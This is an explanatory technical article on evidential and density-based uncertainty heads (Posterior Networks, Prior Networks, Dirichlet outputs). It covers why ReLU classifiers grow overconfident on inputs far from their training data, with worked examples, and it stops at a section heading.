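# Posterior networks and evidential uncertainty heads: how they estimate density, and what is proved about inputs far from the training data

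## What is an uncertainty head, and what should it do with unfamiliar inputs?

An uncertainty head is the last part of a neural network, and it outputs a measure of uncertainty along with the prediction. Ordinary classifiers assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even inputs that belong to none of them. An uncertainty head should flag such inputs, so that a doctor can check a diagnosis or a car can fall back on another sensor. Evidential models are networks whose head expresses a prediction as a count of imaginary observations for each class. Posterior networks are evidential models that derive these counts from an estimate of how common similar inputs were in the training data.

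Consider a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes, and give it a picture of a shoe. Researchers often run this test with MNIST, a collection of digit images, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images; Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used the pair in this way. The last layer of the network produces ten numbers z₁, …, z₁₀, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

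p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

These probabilities always add up to 1, so even when the image is a shoe, softmax has to divide all the probability among the ten digits. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all ten logits doesn't change any probability, so you can't tell from the output how much support the ten classes have in total.

A softmax classifier usually assigns uneven class probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a digit classifier and found that the top class received an average probability of 92% on images of typeface letters and 91% on random noise. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. Sensoy,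 Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, rotated an image of the digit 1 and found that their softmax network labelled it a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, with high probability in both ranges.

Even a prediction that gives every class the same probability would be ambiguous. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes a problem with two classes whose data overlap. A prediction of 50% for each class could mean that the input lies in the overlap, where the classes are equally likely, or that the model has no basis for preferring either one.

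### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone has tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses landed heads. The next toss is still uncertain, and more tosses will not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if we know the true probabilities. Now suppose another coin is bent and nobody has tossed it. The best forecast for the first toss may again be 50%, but the true chance of heads could be 20% or 90%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the probabilities themselves. It comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so each toss reduces it.

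For a classifier of handwritten digits, a scrawl halfway between a 0 and a 6 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of a shoe causes epistemic uncertainty. More training data of the right kind would help only with the shoe. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, call the second kind distributional uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, classify uncertainty about an unknown object as epistemic, as does most work on density-based models.

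The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on the modeller. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention because the same variability can fall on either side, depending on the model class and the features. For example, uncertainty about an illegible digit is aleatoric if the classifier receives only the scan. If the classifier could also record the pen's movement, part of that uncertainty would be epistemic, because it would come from missing information.

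### The Dirichlet distribution

To separate the fair coin from the untossed one, a model has to output more than a single set of probabilities. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over vectors of class probabilities. For K classes it has K positive concentration parameters α₁, …, α_K, and its density at the probability vector p is

Dir(p; α) = p₁^(α₁−1) · … · p_K^(α_K−1) / B(α),

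where the constant B(α) makes the density integrate to 1. Let S stand for the sum of the parameters. The mean probability of class k is m_k = α_k/S, and its variance is m_k(1−m_k)/(S+1). A larger S therefore gives a narrower distribution around the same mean.

Updating a Dirichlet prior with data takes only addition. If class k appears N_k times, the probability of the observations is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(N_k). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior density, which adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters α_k + N_k. The parameters can therefore be read as counts. Under the flat prior Dir(1,1), every possible chance of heads is equally likely, and coin tosses update this prior as follows.

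| Distribution | Tosses since Dir(1,1) | Mean chance of heads | Standard deviation | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1,1) | none | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Dir(50,50) | 49 heads, 49 tails | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Dir(99,1) | 98 heads, no tails | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Dir(1,1) and Dir(50,50) have the same mean, so a softmax output would be the same for both, but the spread of Dir(1,1) is almost six times as large. Dir(50,50) and Dir(99,1) are based on the same number of tosses but different results.

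The last column gives the vacuity, K/S, which is the number of classes divided by the sum of the parameters. It is 1 for a flat prior with no observations and falls towards 0 as observations accumulate. Sensoy and colleagues take it from subjective logic, a theory in which every opinion includes a share for "I do not know". In their example, a model with ten classes assigns evidence worth 40 observations to the first class and none to the others. The parameters are then (41, 1, …, 1), S is 50 and the vacuity is 10/50, or 0.2. Vacuity does not measure conflict within the evidence, so it is 0.02 for both Dir(50,50) and Dir(99,1). A separate measure, dissonance, covers conflict. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats dissonance as neither purely aleatoric nor purely epistemic.

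Malinin and Gales point out that if a network sets α_k = exp(z_k), the mean of its Dirichlet distribution is exactly the softmax output. An ordinary classifier could therefore supply a Dirichlet distribution without any change of architecture. However, the standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the mean, so training leaves the sum S undetermined. For example, adding 5 to every logit multiplies every parameter by about 148, which makes the distribution far narrower without changing the mean or the loss.

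An uncertainty head should assign a lot of evidence to a clear 7, nearly all of it for one class. It should also assign a lot to the scrawl between 0 and 6, but divide it between those two classes. It should assign almost none to the shoe, so that the prediction stays near the flat prior and the vacuity near 1. Ulmer and colleagues warn that this is an ideal, and that the usual way of fitting a network does not reward this behaviour. Much of the research on evidential models looks for ways to reward it.

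### One forward pass instead of several

Older methods also produce a spread of predictions, but they need several network runs for each input. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training several networks (five by default) from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions. Disagreement among the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that one can interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference. To estimate uncertainty, one leaves dropout on at test time, repeats the prediction many times and measures how much it varies.

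A five-member ensemble takes about five times as much computation as one network, both in training and in use, and dropout takes one pass for each sample. A Dirichlet head takes one pass through one network, after which simple formulas give the mean, the variance and the vacuity. Using a single pass matters when a system has to react quickly.

Ulmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout samples and a single evidential network on the classic iris flower data set. One test point lay far from all three species, at roughly equal distances. The ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species, while the evidential network produced an almost flat Dirichlet distribution. The comparison used only three test points and two measurements per flower, so it illustrates the difference but does not establish a general advantage. Gillis and Trappenberg still treat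 deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, so the surest benefit of the Dirichlet head is that it needs less computation.

### Measuring the detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and its simple score, the largest softmax probability, remains a hard baseline to beat. To test OOD detection, researchers train a model on one data set, then mix held-out examples from it with examples from another. The model gives each example an uncertainty score, and the researchers measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

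The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Because the AUROC measures only the ranking, it can be high even when every score is badly wrong as a confidence level. The digit classifier that gave letters an average confidence of 92% still reached an AUROC of 85%, because it gave most real digits even higher confidence. That AUROC is of little help to a user who needs a fixed threshold or reads the 92% literally.

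The second summary is the AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve (also written AUPR). When OOD inputs are the group to find, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The AUC-PR of a random score depends on the mix of inputs, so an AUC-PR means little without this chance level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled all their OOD sets for the digit classifier, digits made up 20% of the examples, so a random score would get 20% with digits as the group to find and 80% with OOD inputs as the group to find. The softmax baseline got 76% and 98%, respectively.

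Difficulty also varies with the choice of OOD data. Benchmarks now often report results for near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, separately from results for far-OOD inputs, which do not. For example, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, use the photo collection ImageNet as the familiar data, with two near-OOD sets and two far-OOD sets, including a collection of textures. In Malinin and Gales's experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network scored by the entropy of its softmax output reached an AUROC of 99.5% against greyscale photographs of objects, but only 92.9% against SEMEION, another collection of handwritten digits with narrower margins. The definition of OOD is broad enough to include SEMEION's images even though each has a correct label among the ten classes.

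### Where the evidence comes from

Two designs from 2018 started the work on Dirichlet heads. The Prior Network of Malinin and Gales trains on both images of known classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. For an image of a known class, the target is a narrow Dirichlet distribution around that class, with parameters that sum to 1,000 for MNIST and to 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For an OOD image, the target is the flat Dirichlet distribution. The loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the targets and the network's outputs, which measure how far one distribution is from another.

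In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the Prior Network raised the AUROC against photographs of house numbers to 98.5%, from 90.8% for an ordinary network. Another experiment isolated what the Dirichlet distribution adds. It used digit images with heavy noise as the familiar data, so that these were hard to classify too, and characters from other alphabets as the unfamiliar data. The entropy of the ordinary network's output barely separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 58.4%. The differential entropy of the Prior Network's Dirichlet distribution, which is highest when the distribution is flat, reached 99.8%.

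Training a Prior Network requires OOD examples. Malinin and Gales generated artificial ones for the digits, and for CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with different classes. Charpentier and colleagues object that such examples aren't available in advance in most applications, and that no finite set can represent everything that is not training data. They also note that nothing limits the parameters a Prior Network assigns to inputs unlike any it was trained on, so it can give a new kind of OOD input arbitrarily high certainty.

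Evidential deep learning, designed by Sensoy and colleagues, needs no OOD examples. It replaces softmax with a non-negative function, uses the outputs as evidence e₁, …, e_K, and sets the Dirichlet parameters to α_k = e_k + 1. The loss for each training image is the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution, which is the sum of the squared error of the mean prediction and the variance around it. Another term penalises evidence for wrong classes, with a weight that grows over the first ten passes through the data. In tests on letters, and on CIFAR-10 classes left out of training, its predictions were closer to uniform than those of dropout, ensembles and several Bayesian networks.

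A plain evidential head outputs the evidence directly. Its loss is computed only on training images, so the evidence it assigns to an unfamiliar image, such as a shoe, is whatever the learned function happens to output, with no upper limit. Hofman and colleagues cite several recent critiques that question whether such models represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

A density-based head computes evidence from the output of the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input x with D numbers into a shorter vector z with H numbers, called the latent code. A probability density over latent codes is a function that is high where codes are common, low where they are rare, and integrates to 1 over the whole space. The head estimates this density from the codes of the training data and converts its value at the code of a new input into evidence. An input whose code lies where training codes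 are rare then gets little evidence, and its prediction stays close to the prior.

The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues works this way and trains without OOD examples. Its response to the shoe depends on both the encoder and the density model, because the density model receives only the latent code. If the encoder gives the shoe nearly the same code as a typical 7, the network assigns the shoe about the same evidence as that 7.

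## Why do networks without a density model become confident far from their data?

As an input to a ReLU network moves ever farther from the training data in almost any direction, the softmax probability of one class tends to 100%. If the network has a plain evidential head instead, its evidence grows without bound in every direction where the raw score of at least one class keeps rising.

### Networks made of flat pieces

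Each layer of such a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector, which together make an affine map. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A very small example has one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 3 · max(0, x − 1).

Below x = 0 both units are off, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, so f(x) = x. Above 1 both are on, so f(x) = 3 − 2x. The graph has three straight pieces, and the last one continues with slope −2 forever, even if the training data contained no x above 1.

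Large networks have the same structure. As long as the same units stay on, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network is one affine map, f(x) = Vx + a. With a single hidden layer, V = W₂ΣW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and Σ is diagonal, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of on and off, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is affine on each. The regions are convex, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Hein and colleagues note that convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure.

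Multiplying an input x by a growing factor t traces a ray from the origin. For an image, this means multiplying every pixel value by t. Hein and colleagues prove that beyond some value of t, the ray stays in a single region. If the ray left a region and later came back, the line between the two visits would run outside the region, which is impossible because the region is convex. The ray can therefore visit each region only once, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

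### The overconfidence theorem

In that last region, each logit is a straight-line function of t:

z_k(tx) = s_k t + a_k, with slope s_k = v_k · x,

where v_k is row k of V. Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. Under this condition, for almost every x there is a class whose softmax probability tends to 1 as t grows.

The proof takes two steps. Two slopes s_j and s_k are equal only if x lies on the plane where v_j · x = v_k · x. Because the rows differ, such planes have no volume, so almost every ray has a single class k* with the largest slope. The softmax probability of this class is

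p_k* = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(s_k* − s_j)t + a_j − a_k*)),

where the sum runs over all other classes j. Every difference s_k* − s_j is positive, so every term in the sum tends to 0 and p_k* tends to 1. The constants a_j affect only how far out this happens.

Suppose a two-class classifier has logits 0.2δ and 0.1δ at distance δ along some ray. The first class then has probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1δ)), which is 73% at δ = 10, 99.3% at δ = 50 and 99.995% at δ = 100. Softmax depends on the difference between the logits, which keeps growing with δ even though both slopes are small and the ratio of the logits stays at two to one.

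A network violates the condition on the rows if all the units of one layer are off in a region, because V is then zero there and all its rows are identical. This happens in the small example where x < 0. The softmax output is then constant along the rest of the ray. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition unless its output were constant anyway.

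In practice, pixel values are bounded, so a valid image can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network gave one class 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Some tests of OOD detection multiply the input by 255, because they give images on a 0–255 scale to a network trained on a 0–1 scale. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

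### Evidence along the same rays

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) lists three common functions for turning a logit z into evidence: ReLU, the exponential function, and softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), a smooth version of ReLU. If a ReLU network produces the logits, the ray lemma applies, and each logit again eventually equals s_k t + a_k.

With ReLU evidence, a class's evidence grows in proportion to t if its slope is positive and eventually drops to zero if its slope is negative. So if at least one slope is positive, the total evidence grows linearly and the vacuity, K/(K + total evidence), tends to 0. The vacuity also tends to 0 with softplus. With exponential evidence, the total grows like exp(s_k* t), so the vacuity falls exponentially. The table applies both functions to the logits 0.2δ and 0.1δ, with one pseudo-count per class added as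 the prior.

| Distance δ | ReLU: total evidence | ReLU: mean for class 1 | ReLU: vacuity | Exponential: total evidence | Exponential: mean for class 1 | Exponential: vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 15 | 0.65 | 0.12 | about 22,000 | 0.993 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.66 | 0.06 | about 485 million | 0.99995 | 0.000000004 |

The ReLU head's mean prediction approaches 2/3, the first class's share of the sum of the two slopes, while the vacuity tends to 0. If both slopes were 0.1, the mean would stay at exactly one half and the vacuity would still tend to 0. The head's output for a remote input would then resemble the output for a coin tossed many times and found to be fair. Softmax confidence would stay at 50% on that ray, because the theorem applies only when one slope is larger than all the others. Vacuity tends to 0 if even one slope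 is positive, so an evidential head can overstate its evidence even where its class probabilities look cautious.

The evidential head does better when all slopes are negative. Logits of −0.1δ and −0.2δ give the same softmax probabilities as 0.2δ and 0.1δ, because the difference between the two logits is the same. But the ReLU evidence is zero for both classes, so the vacuity is 1, as it should be. Pandey and colleagues expect a reasonable evidential model to place OOD inputs in this zero-evidence region, but the training loss doesn't constrain the slopes where there is no training data. In a head with a single linear layer, reversing the ray reverses the sign of every slope, so all slopes can be negative in at most half of the directions.

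Researchers have chosen among the three functions mostly by how well the network trains. If a ReLU head gives a training image zero evidence, the gradient of its loss is also zero and the network learns nothing from it. Pandey and colleagues report that a ReLU head reached about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly 40% lower than an ordinary softmax network. According to Gao and colleagues, most recent work prefers softplus or exponential evidence for this reason. The software library of Hofman and colleagues uses the exponential, though *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) still uses ReLU for its evidential baseline. Switching from ReLU to the exponential makes overconfidence far from the data worse, because evidence then grows exponentially instead of linearly. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) limits the size of the logits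 before applying the exponential, to avoid numerical overflow. This also caps the evidence, but along a ray where a logit has a positive slope, the evidence eventually reaches the cap, so a high cap still means low vacuity.

### What the theory looks like on data

Two moons is a standard toy data set of two interlocking crescents, one per class. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2024) trains a softmax network and a plain evidential network on it and maps their uncertainty across the plane. Both maps show high uncertainty mainly along the boundary between the classes and low uncertainty nearly everywhere else, including at the OOD points. The theorem leads one to expect this pattern, because the two logits are equal on the boundary and their difference grows with distance from it, even in directions that lead away from all the data.

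*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several methods on binary classification. All the fully connected ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities for OOD inputs, while the nonparametric Bayesian models, including a Gaussian process classifier, stayed around 0.5. The paper offers the theorem as a possible explanation.

Ensembles and dropout have a milder form of the same problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied inputs in which only one feature grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. They proved that if the final region's matrix V has no zero entries in any of the networks, the average prediction approaches a fixed value, as do its entropy, the variance between the networks and their mutual information (a measure of disagreement). These uncertainty scores can level off at high values if the networks favour different classes, but they then stop changing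 with distance. On the two moons dataset, Ulmer and Cinà found large open areas of constant certainty for a single network, for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. The effect was weaker for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

Treating the weights as uncertain also helps only in part. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) considers two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The expected logit and the spread caused by the uncertain weights both grow linearly along a ray, so the confidence approaches a constant below 100%, which need not be close to 50%.

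### Networks with other components

The proofs depend on ReLU or a similar piecewise linear function. Many current networks instead use GELU, a smooth function whose output is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results carry over. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) tested GELU networks with one input, trained to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. The outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew without limit in both directions, roughly along straight lines. The exception had only positive input weights, so all its units output almost zero for very negative inputs. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but logits that grow in this way would lead to the same overconfidence.

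Some normalization layers limit how confident a network can become far from its training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalization rescales the features of each input separately, which keeps the logits bounded however large the input is. This bound prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%, but it may still allow 99%. With batch normalization, the logits can still grow, because it uses fixed statistics from the training data at test time. Unfamiliar inputs also don't always lead to extreme confidence. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant, average prediction as the inputs became less familiar.

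### Why a temperature cannot fix it

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides all logits by a constant T, chosen so that confidence on held-out familiar data matches accuracy. In the example with logits 0.2δ and 0.1δ, confidence passes 99.9% at a distance of about 69, or about 690 with T = 10. The slopes are smaller but keep their order, so confidence still approaches 1 as δ grows. In a two-class problem, T doesn't change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. Dividing the logits of an evidential head by T likewise leaves positive slopes positive.

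Gillis and Trappenberg likewise conclude that post-training calibration in general improves confidence estimates on familiar data but does not help the network recognize unfamiliar inputs. A temperature that rose fast enough with distance from the data could prevent overconfidence far away, but setting it would require measuring that distance. Hein and colleagues show that the architecture causes the overconfidence, since radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

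### Why sample OOD data covers only part of the space

One can also train a network to be uncertain on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, and at each training step they searched the neighbourhood of each image for the version with the highest confidence. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 76.4% both before and after. Scaling inputs far enough from the data still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network and from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the MNIST network. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9.

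Rashid and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on a large collection of unrelated images. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images were classified as familiar, then measured the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that were also classified as familiar. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced this share from 51.1% to 11.7% on six ordinary OOD sets. On noise images multiplied by 10,000, the share was 100% with or without outlier exposure.

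Adding a class for "none of the above" gives erratic results, because the extra logit is also affine in the outermost regions and is the largest only in directions where its slope is largest. On MNIST, such a network rejected all noise images multiplied by 10,000 but accepted as familiar 99.9% of noise images shifted by 10,000 units in random directions.

The theorem also applies to a Prior Network built from ReLU layers, whatever examples its training included, because the mean of its Dirichlet distribution is a softmax output. Gillis and Trappenberg write that training on representative OOD examples removes Prior Networks' overconfidence on far-OOD inputs, but that claim is too strong for networks with ReLU layers.

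Rashid and colleagues solved the problem by building the extra logit from the squares of the network's features, so that it eventually outgrows every ordinary logit. Their method classified no far-away inputs as familiar, and only 6.0% of the ordinary OOD images for CIFAR-10, but it needs OOD examples in training. They also fitted a mixture of Gaussian densities to the features of an ordinary network, which requires no OOD examples. This second method also classified no far-away inputs as familiar, but it classified 38.0% of the ordinary OOD images as familiar.

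## How does the Posterior Network turn a density into a confidence?

The Posterior Network of Charpentier and colleagues estimates a separate probability density for each class over the latent codes of the training data. For a new input, it computes the evidence for each class by multiplying that class's density at the input's code by the number of training examples in the class.

### From an input to Dirichlet parameters

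By default the latent code z has H = 6 numbers, so the encoder turns a CIFAR-10 photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, into a point in six-dimensional space. One density model per class then gives p(z | c), the density of class c at that point. If the training data contain N_c examples of class c, the evidence for the class is

β_c = N_c · p(z | c).

The network adds one pseudo-count per class as a flat prior, which gives the Dirichlet parameters

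α_c = 1 + β_c.

The usual formulas then give the mean prediction, its variance and the vacuity. The network has no separate softmax classifier. The densities determine both the predicted class and the amount of evidence, so a poor density estimate can also lower accuracy.

Evidence is only loosely a count. With a one-dimensional code, N_c · p(z | c) is the number of training codes per unit of length around z. It is rarely a whole number, and it exceeds N_c wherever the density p(z | c) is above 1. For example, a class with 1,000 examples whose codes follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has evidence of about 3,990 at its centre. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), which reuses this construction, describes the counts as learned evidence weights.

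### Normalizing flows

Each class density is a normalizing flow, an invertible, trainable map T that links the latent code to a point u = T(z) with a simple base density p_u, such as a standard Gaussian. As Ulmer and colleagues point out, the flow therefore maps the encoder's latent space into a second latent space. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of the code:

p(z) = p_u(T(z)) · |det J(z)|.

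J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T at z, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much T stretches a small volume around z. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the formula as conservation of probability, meaning that a small region around z must hold the same probability as its image around u. If T doubles the size of the region, the density at z must be twice the base density at u. For example, if T(z) = 2z and the base is a standard Gaussian, the density at zero is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, and z has a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the map only moves probability, the density integrates to 1 whatever parameter values training produces.

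By default, Charpentier and colleagues use radial flows, in the form given by Rezende and Mohamed (2015), in *Variational Inference with Normalizing Flows*. A radial flow has a centre z₀ and two numbers, a > 0 and b > −a. With r for the distance between z and z₀, the map is

T(z) = z + b · (z − z₀) / (a + r),

and its Jacobian determinant is

det J(z) = (1 + ab/(a + r)²) · (1 + b/(a + r))^(H−1).

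The map moves each point along the line joining it to the centre, changing its distance from r to r + br/(a + r). The first factor is the derivative of this new distance with respect to r, and it measures the stretch along the line. The second factor comes from the H − 1 directions at right angles to the line, in each of which the map stretches by the ratio of the new distance to the old, 1 + b/(a + r). The condition b > −a makes the new distance increase with the old one, so no two points land in the same place.

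If b is positive, the flow raises the density at the centre and lowers it farther away. In one dimension, with a = b = 1 and a standard Gaussian base, the density rises from 0.40 to 0.80 at the centre and falls from 0.0044 to 0.0004 at distance 3.

One radial flow makes only a simple change, so the Posterior Network chains six of them for each class. The logarithm of the final density is the logarithm of the base density plus the logarithms of the six determinants. Papamakarios and colleagues show that flows in general can represent any density that satisfies mild conditions, but add that the only clear way to make radial flows more flexible is to chain more of them. The review *Normalizing Flows* (2019) calls radial flows simple and not widely used, and notes that their inverses are hard to compute. The Posterior Network doesn't need the inverses, because it only evaluates densities and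 never generates new codes. Charpentier and colleagues count only 80 flow parameters per class, compared with 138 million parameters for VGG16, one of their image encoders.

The evidence is mixed on whether this simplicity does harm. On Sensorless Drive, a data set of electric motor measurements, Charpentier and colleagues found that radial flows of size 2 detected unfamiliar classes better than flows of size 6, with an AUC-PR of 98.0% against 88.7%, though the smaller flows were two percentage points less accurate. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) reports the opposite result for photographs. It covers the Natural Posterior Network, a successor with a single density for all classes. For a model trained on CIFAR-100, a more flexible flow raised the average AUROC of the evidence score from 51.0%, barely better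 than guessing, to 72.9%, while accuracy hardly changed.

### The prediction as a weighted average

The mean prediction has a simple form. Let N be the total number of training examples, let P(c) = N_c/N be the share of class c, and let p(z) be the overall density of codes, which is the sum of P(c) · p(z | c) over the classes. By Bayes' theorem, P(c) · p(z | c) = P(c | z) · p(z), where P(c | z) is the probability of class c given the code. The evidence for class c is therefore N · p(z) · P(c | z), and the mean prediction for K classes is

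m_c = (1 + N · p(z) · P(c | z)) / (K + N · p(z)).

We can rewrite this as a weighted average of the flat prior and the class posterior:

m_c = w · (1/K) + (1 − w) · P(c | z), with w = K / (K + N · p(z)).

The Dirichlet parameters sum to K + N · p(z), so the weight w equals the vacuity. A vacuity of 0.3 means the prediction is 30% flat prior and 70% class posterior.

As the density p(z) tends to zero, w tends to 1 and the predicted probability of every class tends to 1/K. As the density grows without limit, w tends to 0, the prediction tends to P(c | z), and the variance of the Dirichlet distribution tends to zero. The same happens at any fixed code with positive density as the number of training examples grows. Charpentier and colleagues write that the prediction for very likely inputs converges to the true class probabilities, but this holds only if the fitted densities are correct, because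 P(c | z) is computed from them.

### An example with two classes

Suppose the latent code is a single number and each of two classes has 1,000 training examples. The codes follow a Gaussian with mean −2 for class 1 and mean 2 for class 2, both with standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the flows have learned both densities exactly.

| Code z | α₁ | α₂ | Mean prediction for class 2 | Vacuity | Class posterior for class 2 |
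|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 400 | 99.7% | 0.005 | 99.97% |
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 50% | 0.02 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 84% | 0.31 | 99.9999998% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | over 99.99999999% |

At z = 2, the centre of class 2, the network has a lot of evidence, nearly all of it for that class. At z = 0 the classes overlap, so the evidence is substantial but evenly divided. At z = 8 there is almost no evidence, and the prediction returns to the flat prior. The network predicts 50% for each class at both z = 0 and z = 8, but vacuity is 0.02 at z = 0 and 1.0 at z = 8.

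The last column shows what a softmax classifier would predict if it had learned the class probabilities perfectly. Its logits would differ by 4z, so it would be almost certain even at z = 8. The Posterior Network uses the same class posterior but gives it less weight as the density falls.

The prediction returns to the prior only at some distance from the training data. The code z = 5 lies three standard deviations from the nearest class centre, and only about one in 740 training examples of class 2 lies beyond it. The network still gives class 2 a probability of 84% there, because the 4.4 pseudo-observations from the data outweigh the prior's two. The evidence falls below one pseudo-observation only beyond z = 5.5.

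More training data makes the network more confident at the same code. With 100,000 examples per class, the evidence at z = 5 would be 443 and the prediction 99.8%. This confidence is reasonable if the density is accurate there, since the training data would then include many codes near z = 5. But few examples lie in the tail of a density, so its height there depends heavily on how the flow happens to extrapolate.

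Charpentier and colleagues also examined how the evidence changes between real images by blending pairs of handwritten digits in 20 steps, from a 5 to a 4, then to a 6, a 2 and back to the 5. The network classified the clean digits correctly and confidently, but on the blends its predictions were more balanced across the classes and its evidence was lower.

### The certainty budget

Because each density integrates to 1, the evidence for a class has a fixed total over the latent space:

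∫ β_c dz = N_c · ∫ p(z | c) dz = N_c.

Charpentier and colleagues call this total a certainty budget. The budget for all classes together is N, which is 2,000 in the example. Training raises the density at the codes of training examples, so the density must fall elsewhere for the integral to stay at 1. The network can thus learn to give little evidence to unfamiliar codes without seeing any examples of them. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same mechanism with a single density. A plain evidential head has no such total, because nothing limits its evidence far from the data.

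The budget limits how much of the latent space can have high evidence. A region where the evidence is at least 10 everywhere can have a volume of at most N/10, because a larger region would exceed the whole budget by itself. In the example, the limit is 200 units of length, and the evidence exceeds 10 on a stretch of about 9.4 units.

However, the budget applies to latent codes, not inputs. The encoder can map any number of different inputs to the same small region, so the budget doesn't determine which inputs get high evidence. The size of the evidence also depends on the scale of the codes. If the encoder shrank all codes in a six-dimensional latent space by a factor of ten, the densities around them could become a million times higher while still integrating to 1.

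### Why the density covers a small latent space

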